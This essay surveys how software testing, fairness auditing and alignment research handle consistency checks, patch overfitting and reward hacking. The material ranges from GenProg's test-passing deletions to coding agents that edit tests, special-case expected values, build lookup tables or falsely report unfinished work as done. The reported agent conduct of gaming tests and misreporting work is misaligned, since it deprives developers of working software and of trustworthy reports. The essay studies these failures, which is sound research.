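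Published false-alarm rates for older language software are similar, so language models do not seem to have made this problem worse. But a company that ran a million tests at these rates would have 180,000 violations and no easy way to separate the real faults from the false alarms.

### Checks for systems that people cannot mark

Such tests are especially useful to alignment researchers, who expect to supervise systems whose answers nobody can verify. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) address this problem with a rule that has the same form as a metamorphic relation: if inputs satisfy a condition $P$, then the correct outputs, whatever they are, must satisfy a condition $Q$. When a model's outputs violate $Q$, at least one of them is wrong.

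Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than people and rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns, where castling is impossible, does not change who is winning, and neither does playing the only legal move. In 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotations and reflections changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In 400,000 positions from a chess database, forced moves changed it by that much in 0.05% of cases. These failures are rare but can be severe. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after that move was played.

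The second test covered forecasts, which nobody can check for accuracy until the event happens. The table gives the share of strong violations (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities that an event will and will not happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words has the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
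| Monotonicity | Forecasts of records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues found fewer than a fifth as many strong violations when they repeated a question word for word as when they paraphrased it, so randomness could not explain most of the violations. The newer model did much better on the simple checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule, which suggests that harder relations may stay useful for testing as models improve.

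In the third test, the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo decide on bail for 1,560 criminal suspects, using records that ProPublica had gathered for its investigation of COMPAS. They then made each record better or worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but not on a worse one.

This paper links all three fields. Fluri and colleagues call their method an instance of metamorphic testing, relate it to scalable oversight, and note that most fairness measures also check whether a prediction stays the same across people or groups. They credit Maria Christakis, a software-testing researcher, and her colleagues with a similar, earlier legal experiment on simpler models. Fluri and colleagues say their own work differs because it focuses on answers that are beyond human knowledge, not just expensive to obtain. In the acknowledgements,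 they thank both Christakis and Owain Evans, an alignment researcher.

### What else a change of name changes

"Lakisha" and "Emily" may suggest different ages or social classes as well as different races. If changing the name lowers the score, the tester knows that the name matters but not why. Whoever has to repair the model needs to know the reason, even though an applicant who lost an interview may not care about it.

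Some tests change far more than a name. *GenFair* reports that 73% of its tests on GPT-4 exposed a fairness fault, which it detects from differences in the tone of the responses. In its worked example, the first prompt describes a young female engineer who is a beginner in severe financial hardship, and the second describes a male, senior engineer in financial hardship that is not called severe. A good careers adviser would also respond differently to these two people. If other pairs are like this one, the 73% includes many tests in which the difference in tone has nothing to do with discrimination.

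A test can miss a violation if too little changes between the two inputs. In 2016 Amazon used software to decide which parts of American cities would get free same-day delivery, and the software left out minority neighbourhoods. Galhotra and colleagues explain that it did not consider race explicitly but relied on characteristics correlated with race. A tester who changed only the residents' race would have found no violation, because race was not an input.

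Galhotra and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one characteristic alone can produce test cases that hardly exist in reality, such as a teenager with the education of a 50-year-old. Another tool, FairML, changes correlated characteristics together, which makes its test cases more realistic but can hide some discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues instead propose running the test on a realistic population rather than on every possible input. Neither approach determines which correlated characteristics an employer may legitimately consider.

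### Consistent and wrong

A model that gives every applicant 50 points passes any test that requires two scores to be equal. A more realistic model can pass by making the same mistake twice. Cho and colleagues had labelled data, so they could see how often this happened. In about 27% of their tests, the first answer was wrong but the relation still held. In only 10% was the first answer wrong and the relation violated, so the tests missed nearly three quarters of the wrong first answers. In question answering, they missed about seven in eight. Another 11% of the tests exposed faults where the first answer was right and the second presumably was not.

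In practice, though, consistency can indicate accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election and will trade at those prices. The gambler sells the forecaster a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collects $1.20, and pays out at most a dollar. Across ten checks, forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities in one set of questions. For negation it was 0.60 in that set and −0.36 in another, so the choice of check matters greatly. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

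A consistency score becomes less closely linked to accuracy once somebody tries to improve the score. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted related forecasts until they were consistent with each other. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and it did not reliably improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also point out that answering 50% to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks.

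Alignment researchers have since trained models to satisfy such relations, a method they call consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way to a prompt with or without irrelevant additions. This reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, and made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised by their wording.

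Consistency training probably owes little to metamorphic testing. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trace it to an older machine-learning practice of training models to give stable outputs, which other researchers adapted for language models. Alignment researchers therefore seem to have got the training method from machine learning, although their papers document how they took the related test from software engineering.

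Training a model to be consistent can also make it consistently wrong. Africa and Mani tried seven forms of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately taught to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking, but more often than not it made sycophancy worse, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. They suggest that the training tends to suppress bad behaviour that varies with the wording of a prompt and to reinforce bad behaviour that is already stable.

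A metamorphic relation also has to specify which changes to the input should make no difference, and a user's opinion is a difficult case because users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four training methods on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". After training, the models followed wrong hints much less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence. All four methods reward a model fully for ignoring the hint, so they don't teach it to recognise when the user is right. The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues had always put it before the question during training, and when they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect.

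## Passing the test without doing the task

A model can learn to satisfy a consistency check without giving better answers, and the same can happen with almost any check used to select or train a program. Software-testing researchers use the term "patch overfitting" for an automatic repair that passes the tests that guided it but is wrong on other inputs. Fairness researchers usually call the problem a bad proxy, and alignment researchers call it reward hacking. Software-testing researchers had measured patch overfitting by 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made reward hacking part of the alignment research agenda.

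### How GenProg searches for a repair

Suppose the employer's payroll program crashes for anyone on unpaid leave because it calculates a pension contribution by dividing by the hours worked. The program passes nine of the tester's ten tests. An automatic repair tool looks for a change to the program that makes all ten pass.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, describes how GenProg, the best-known early tool of this kind, imitates evolution. GenProg first finds the statements that run during the failing test, since the fault is probably among them. It then makes a population of random patches, which delete code or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program. Code is repetitive, so a correct version of the faulty step may already exist in the program. GenProg runs the tests on each patched program and calculates its fitness, a weighted count of the tests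 it passes. Fitter patches are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg combines and alters them. The search ends when a patched program passes every test or time runs out.

One of the easiest ways to fix the crash in the payroll program is to delete the pension calculation. If none of the ten tests checks a pension contribution, the patch passes them all, even though it stops everyone's pension contributions.

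### Two correct repairs out of 105

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these patches and those of two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. The paper calls a patch plausible if the program gives correct outputs on all the tests that guided the repair, and correct if it removes the defect.

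| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, no reported patch passed even the tests it was supposed to have passed. Qi and colleagues traced this to "weak proxies", acceptance tests that check something easier than the output. Some checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means that nothing went wrong, so a program could pass by ending early and printing nonsense. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that when the defect was in the interpreter for the PHP programming language, the patched interpreter was part of the system that judged its own tests.

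GenProg often produced several patches for one defect. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion or a single added instruction to return or exit early. Some of these patches opened new security holes. To show how little the elaborate search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali did at least as well as the other three tools, as the table shows.

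They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed each wrong patch, and this time it found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have built a correct patch. Another tool could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have built only three of those. The fitness score also gave the search little guidance, because most defects caused only one test to fail and a nearly correct patch therefore scored no better than the original program. Counting all 105 defects is somewhat unfair to GenProg, since 36 of the "defects" were deliberate changes by developers to what the program did. But GenProg's own developers had chosen the benchmark and reported their success rate on it.

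The problem also appeared on another benchmark. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) ran three tools on 224 Java bugs and obtained 84 patches for 47 of them. They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and lacked the expertise to judge the other 12. They used one of the tools, a Java version of Kali, to find weak tests. If a program still passes its tests after losing some of its code, the tests probably check little of what that code should do.

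### Tests that the repair tool never sees

Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues measured overfitting more directly. Their team included GenProg developer Claire Le Goues and Yuriy Brun, who later helped create the fairness-testing tool Themis. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs students had submitted as homework. Each program had two test suites. The instructor had written one from the assignment's description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The repair tool used one suite to build a patch, and the researchers used the other to judge it. They took this idea from machine learning and called the first suite training data and the second held-out data.

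Patches often broke behaviour that the first suite did not cover. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Suites that covered more of the program led to better patches, as did suites written by a person instead of a machine. Trimming a patch to its essential changes did not reduce overfitting. Students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the rates may not apply to large software, but the two-suite method can.

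### Health costs in place of health needs

The hospital model that used predicted costs as a proxy for health needs also predicted those costs well. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues published a study of it in *Science* in 2019. Hospitals automatically considered patients for extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so the model ranked Black patients lower. If the hospitals had chosen between Black and White patients by health, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the model's developer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

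The payroll tests check the right thing in too few cases, so a second test suite like that of Smith and colleagues can reveal the missing pensions. The hospital model's target lacked construct validity, so the remedy was to change it.

### Goodhart's law and the size of the gap

Alignment researchers often explain such failures with Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. GenProg fits the law well. Passing the tests was reasonable evidence of a good program when the programmer was trying to write one, but much weaker evidence once a search had tried thousands of changes purely to pass them. The hospital model fits less well, because cost was already a poor measure of Black patients' needs before anyone trained a model on it.

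Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define their subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking is the more common name when the objective is a reward or a test score. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) turn this into a number for programming tasks. Write $s_{\text{val}}(c)$ for the share of visible tests that a program $c$ passes, and $s_{\text{test}}(c)$ for the share of held-out tests. The reward hacking gap is

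$$\Delta(c)=s_{\text{val}}(c)-s_{\text{test}}(c).$$

A program that passes every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. Sion and April use a stricter measure, the probability that a program passes all the visible tests minus the probability that it passes all the hidden ones. If ten programs each pass all the visible tests but fail one hidden test in twenty, the average gap is five points by the first measure and 100 by the second. For a payroll program, where one wrong tax rule can affect thousands of people, the second measure may be closer to what the employer cares about.

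Both formulas depend on the held-out tests measuring the right thing. If those tests checked predicted costs, the hospital model would have almost no gap. A positive gap also does not identify its cause, because an honest programmer who couldn't do the hard parts would produce one too.

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that some distortion is unavoidable. They adapt a result from economics, published by Holmström and Milgrom in 1991, about employees who neglect whatever their employer cannot measure. Write $w_i$ for how much the developer cares about quality $i$, $r_i$ for its weight in the evaluation (zero if nobody measures it), and $\lambda$ for how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, between 0 and 1. The system then acts as if quality $i$ had the weight

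$$\tilde w_i=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i.$$

Suppose a developer cares equally about passing tests and readable code, so both have $w_i=1$. The evaluation measures only the tests, with $r_i=1$, and $\lambda$ is one half. The effective weights are then 1 for tests and 0.5 for readability. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system gives 80% of its effort to the tests, although the developer would want an even split.

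Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The proof is sound as economics, but much of its result follows from assuming that the evaluation influences behaviour and doesn't cover everything. It gives a reason to expect neglect, which is milder than cheating, and the size of the effect depends on quantities that someone would have to measure.

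### How GenProg became an alignment example

Alignment researchers heard about GenProg through a collection of funny stories. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who use simulated evolution for stories about results that had surprised them, and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Westley Weimer, another of GenProg's developers, was a co-author. In one story, GenProg had to repair a program that sorted numbers, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another project, where the fitness function limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

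In the best-known story, tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many obviously broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One had deleted the files when it ran, so the tests had no answers to compare against and gave every program full marks. Lehman and colleagues say this happened in "other experiments", without naming GenProg in that sentence.

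Alignment researchers took up these stories. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind announced a master list in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, as a resource for AI researchers. In a public copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the stories of the empty list and the deleted files each have an entry. Both entries name GenProg, credit Lehman and colleagues, and give a 2013 paper by Weimer as the original source. In the 2018 account, one random program happened to delete the files, but in Krakovna's list GenProg "learns to delete" them, which sounds more like a strategy. Boing Boing, a popular blog, then repeated the list's wording to a wider audience.

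Neither entry cites the two repair studies of 2015, so alignment researchers learned of GenProg's most memorable failures without the evidence of how often it failed. The account by Lehman and colleagues may have misled them, since it describes GenProg as "often successful" three years after Qi and colleagues had found that it correctly repaired only two of 105 defects. A list of striking examples is also poorly suited to reporting failure rates. Krakovna wanted behaviour that was clearly a hack, and a patch that quietly removes a security check is less striking than a program that deletes the answers it is tested against.

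One story on the list had already influenced software testing. In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced an enormous force that overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which gave a perfect score for gentleness. According to Lehman and colleagues, this led to ideas for using evolution to find bugs, and later researchers recognised that work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering. Alignment researchers treated the same incident as a warning about objectives.

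### Coding agents and impossible tests

Language models can now act as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and read the results. Developers often have them work until the tests pass, so the tests serve the same purpose as they did for GenProg. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to recognise by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. An agent could then pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated. Zhong and colleagues credit the idea of altering tests to mutation testing, in which software testers plant small faults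 in a program to check whether its tests detect them.

GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, when one expected value in the tests was changed to a wrong one. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests. Others recognised the specific test and returned the value needed to pass it, counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

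On short problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain the flaw. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. The experiment measures what an agent does when it cannot succeed honestly. Most everyday tasks have a legitimate solution, so the cheating rate shouldn't be read as the share of everyday work that is dishonest.

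In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games. For instance, a hidden file might contain the solution to a word puzzle, and the software recorded whether the model opened it. On average, twelve models took at least one such opportunity in 17.2% of three-game sessions, with individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. In separate experiments, most models cheated more as the games got harder, and explicit prohibitions reduced cheating but did not end it. In series of ten games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The measure is somewhat crude because it counts opening the file as cheating even if the model was only looking around.

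### Large programs and held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 larger tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, whose reference solutions ran from 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the held-out tests combined them, as real users would. In a database task, for example, visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test required both in one query. The written specification included such combinations, so a program that met it should pass both suites.

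Agents could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and weaker models tended to have larger gaps.

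The most blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, where its "compiler" then looked up the answers. It passed 97% of visible tests and no held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of held-out ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

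Such exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had built each database feature as a separate piece that could not share information with the others. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not deliberate, but still count it as reward hacking. "Patch overfitting" would be a better term because it doesn't imply intent. Better tests did not always help. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to nine, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points.

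Held-out tests are less useful when the cheating is obvious. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents short problems with test files they could easily edit. A language model that read the agents' work caught the unambiguous cases very well, and held-out tests added little. But few people or models reading 20,000 lines of database code would notice that two features cannot work together unless somebody tried using them together.

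Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, describe a failure that held-out tests of behaviour would miss. They asked two agents to build a reusable library for displaying data tables, along with anything needed to demonstrate it. When the agents had no access to the 222 tests, they built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In 11 of the 12 runs where agents could use the tests, they scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour in the demonstration page and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. One agent reported that its implementation was finished when there was no library. Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries to confirm that the tested behaviour came from the page. In one case, the page still passed all 29 tests for resizing columns.

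They decline to call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and revealed nothing they shouldn't have. Krakovna's definition still seems to cover it if the objective is to pass the tests. The disagreement is about whether "reward hacking" describes a flaw in the measure or the behaviour of the system that satisfies it.

### Tests that reward a wrong patch

When developers use tests as the reward in training, a weak test can teach a model to write wrong patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines this risk. A language model received a bug report, the tests and part of the correct fix, and tried to write a wrong patch that would still pass. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the correct fix and looked for inputs on which they differed. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, one that behaved differently from the correct fix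 passed the tests on 11 of 49 SWE-bench tasks (22.4%). With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%.

The attacker plays the same role as Kali did for Java programs, but is far more ingenious. One of its patches checked which functions were running and applied the fix unless it found two particular tests among them. The attacker was told to cheat, so the percentages reflect how well the tests catch cheating, as well as how skilled the attacker is. A patch that differs from the developer's fix may also be acceptable. With Sonnet 5.5, the two differed on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks.

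Rajan also checked successful repairs that other researchers had used to train a coding model. Of the 873 repairs, 19.4% differed from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong. One repair judged wrong checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table. No person reviewed the model's judgements, but two further model reviews gave similar results. Rajan does not claim that the bad examples harmed the trained model.

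Adding tests to block the exploits is difficult because a new test can also reject the correct fix. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 61.9% of them did this. The audit therefore kept only tests that the correct fix passed and the wrong fix failed, which gave it working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data.

Software-engineering researchers have studied the same kind of agent on the same benchmark, using their field's older vocabulary. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examined how five agents built on 2024 language models handled 500 SWE-bench tasks. The agents did well on simple fixes, but for bugs with complicated logic they often wrote long, overfitted patches that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Overfitting was less common where more tests constrained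 the repair. This agrees with the 2015 results on student programs, although the C compiler experiment shows that the pattern has exceptions.

### Who cites the repair studies

Zhao and colleagues cite neither of the 2015 repair studies nor the 2018 collection of stories. They trace reward hacking through reinforcement learning, Krakovna's work and Goodhart's law, and present SpecBench as the first coding benchmark to measure it with two test suites. Eleven years earlier, Smith and colleagues had used two suites for each program to measure the same kind of gap in much smaller programs. Zhao and colleagues could have arrived at the idea without knowing about that study, because machine-learning researchers had been holding back test data for decades. Smith and colleagues had borrowed the idea from that field too.

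Other recent papers do make the connection. The audit by Wu and colleagues cites the 2015 repair studies as its first two references and traces the problem from GenProg to current coding agents. *ExecCritic* (2026), which describes a way to train coding agents to write and use tests, also cites Qi and colleagues. At least some people working on coding agents have therefore read the repair literature, but these works are too few to show how common the omission is.

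Martin Rinard, who co-wrote the 2015 study that exposed the problems with GenProg's patches, has since adopted the alignment term. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) tests a compiler written entirely by a coding agent under a developer's supervision. The agent had checked its work on only a small set of benchmark programs, so Rinard asked whether it had "reward hacked" the compiler, and whether a second agent had done the same with its repairs. He found no evidence of either, which is useful to compare with the results of studies designed to provoke cheating.

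### What coding agents add

GenProg's patches, the hospital's scores and the agent's lookup table all came from processes that selected for a measurable result and achieved it. The processes differ in what they can take into account. GenProg changed code at random and kept whatever scored well on its tests, without ever reading them, and the program that deleted the answer files showed no sign of planning. The hospital model predicted costs and could not affect how people judged it.

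Unlike GenProg or the hospital model, a coding agent can read the tests, infer how the grading works and choose its actions accordingly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies hacks on software tasks. One category is "evaluator-aware patching", where an agent reasons about hidden tests or the grading procedure while deciding what to submit. Another is tampering with the tests, and in one example the agent acknowledged a rule against changing them and then changed them anyway.

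However, tampering with the evaluation and behaving differently under test are both older than coding agents. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested after every mutation, removing any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing in response. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, and some escaped removal. The organisms did this without reasoning about Ofria, so a developer who sees a program behave well only during tests cannot conclude that it understands what a test is.

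Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself. The deleted answer files show that even a very simple system can do this by accident, but a capable agent can do it on purpose and in places its developers have never seen. Ofria could find the loophole in his test by looking at one fixed set of inputs, but an agent may invent a new method for each task.

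The same abilities give developers a remedy that GenProg's developers didn't have. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3 model. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

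## Searching for failures

Letting a coding agent ask for help works only if the agent notices a problem and reports it, so developers also need to find failures that no system reports and nobody has thought to check for. Software testers generate large numbers of inputs and measure how much of the program those inputs run. Fairness researchers examine products that companies already sell, and alignment researchers try to provoke bad behaviour, preferably before release. These searches differ in who chooses the failures to look for, how much access the searchers need, and when they stop.

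### Coverage for neural networks

Software testers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. If no test runs a payroll program's rule for unpaid leave, the tests cannot reveal a fault in that rule. Testers can use gaps in coverage to decide what to test next and an agreed percentage to decide when to stop, though full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct.

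Code coverage says little about a learned model, because almost every input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input was enough to reach 100% code coverage on most of the systems they tested. They proposed measuring neurons instead. Many learned models are neural networks, made up of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives, according to the model's weights, and outputs a new number. Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the set of test inputs, $\text{out}(n,x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ for the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

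$$\text{NCov}(T)=\frac{\#\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}}{\#N}.$$

The paper's version of this formula has "for all" instead of "for some", but its algorithm counts a neuron as soon as one input activates it. In the paper's small example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for coverage with a network that distinguishes faces from cars. It might mistake a clown for a car because few other pictures activate both its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron. But their measure counts each neuron separately. An ordinary face and a red car would together cover both neurons, so the tester might never try a clown.

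DeepXplore, the tool, looks for errors and coverage together. It starts with an image that several separately trained networks all put in the same class $c$, such as "car". It then picks one network, $j$, and one neuron, $n$, that no test has yet activated, and changes the image step by step to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. The first term keeps the other networks classifying the image as "car", the second pushes network $j$ towards a different class, and the third activates the neuron. At each step, the tool calculates which small change to the image would raise the total fastest. The tester can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as dimmer light or specks of dirt on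 the lens.

When networks built for the same task disagree about an image, at least one must be wrong, so testers can find errors without labelling the images. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks and found an average of one such disagreement per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving system correctly turned left, but when the same scene was slightly darker, it turned right into a guard rail.

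The tester chooses the starting images and the permitted changes but does not have to specify a failure in advance. The method needs multiple networks that do the same job and full access to each one's internal calculations. It misses any mistake that all the networks share. The search stops when coverage reaches a level the tester has chosen, which makes sense only if higher coverage means a more thorough test.

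### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked this on eight image-processing networks. They used two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed enough to make a model err but so slightly that people hardly notice. They added a term to these methods that activated more neurons, and so produced 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only two of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 results. They warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they do not call it useless. Their results resemble the failures of proxies in the previous section, since a search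 can raise coverage with strange images that reveal nothing about normal use.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the early tools found errors because of the adversarial part of their search rather than because of coverage. In DeepXplore, that part would be the terms that push one network to give a different output from the others.

In 2023, a different group tried to improve the measure with Neural Coverage, which has no threshold and uses the spread of neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show why testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test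 suite has less "coverage". Neural Coverage avoids this by ignoring tests that would reduce the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Running the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 first gives a final score of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. On a large image collection, shuffling the tests changed the score by up to 10.4%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot know how much remains to cover.

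Results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied several coverage measures to models including GPT-2 and Llama. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being unfamiliar. Using coverage to guide the search slightly increased the number of adversarial examples (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%). The measures worked better for checking whether a test suite was varied, succeeding in most of the 33 set-ups.

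Attacks that ignore coverage find more defects than coverage-driven testing, but the two methods seem to find different kinds of defect. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining a model with such attacks does not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing finds. Kim and colleagues also point out that most studies have judged coverage only by adversarial examples. They would rather plant realistic faults, such as a developer's mistakes in the code or training settings, and see which measures help to find them.

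### Auditing products from outside

Companies rarely let fairness researchers see inside their models, so auditors often use a product as an ordinary customer would. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that label a photographed face "male" or "female". They came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. (Gebru was working at Microsoft Research at the time.)

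Existing photograph collections were unsuitable because most people in them had lighter skin (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, together, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each person a final skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each can include people who look very different.

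| Product, 2017 | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

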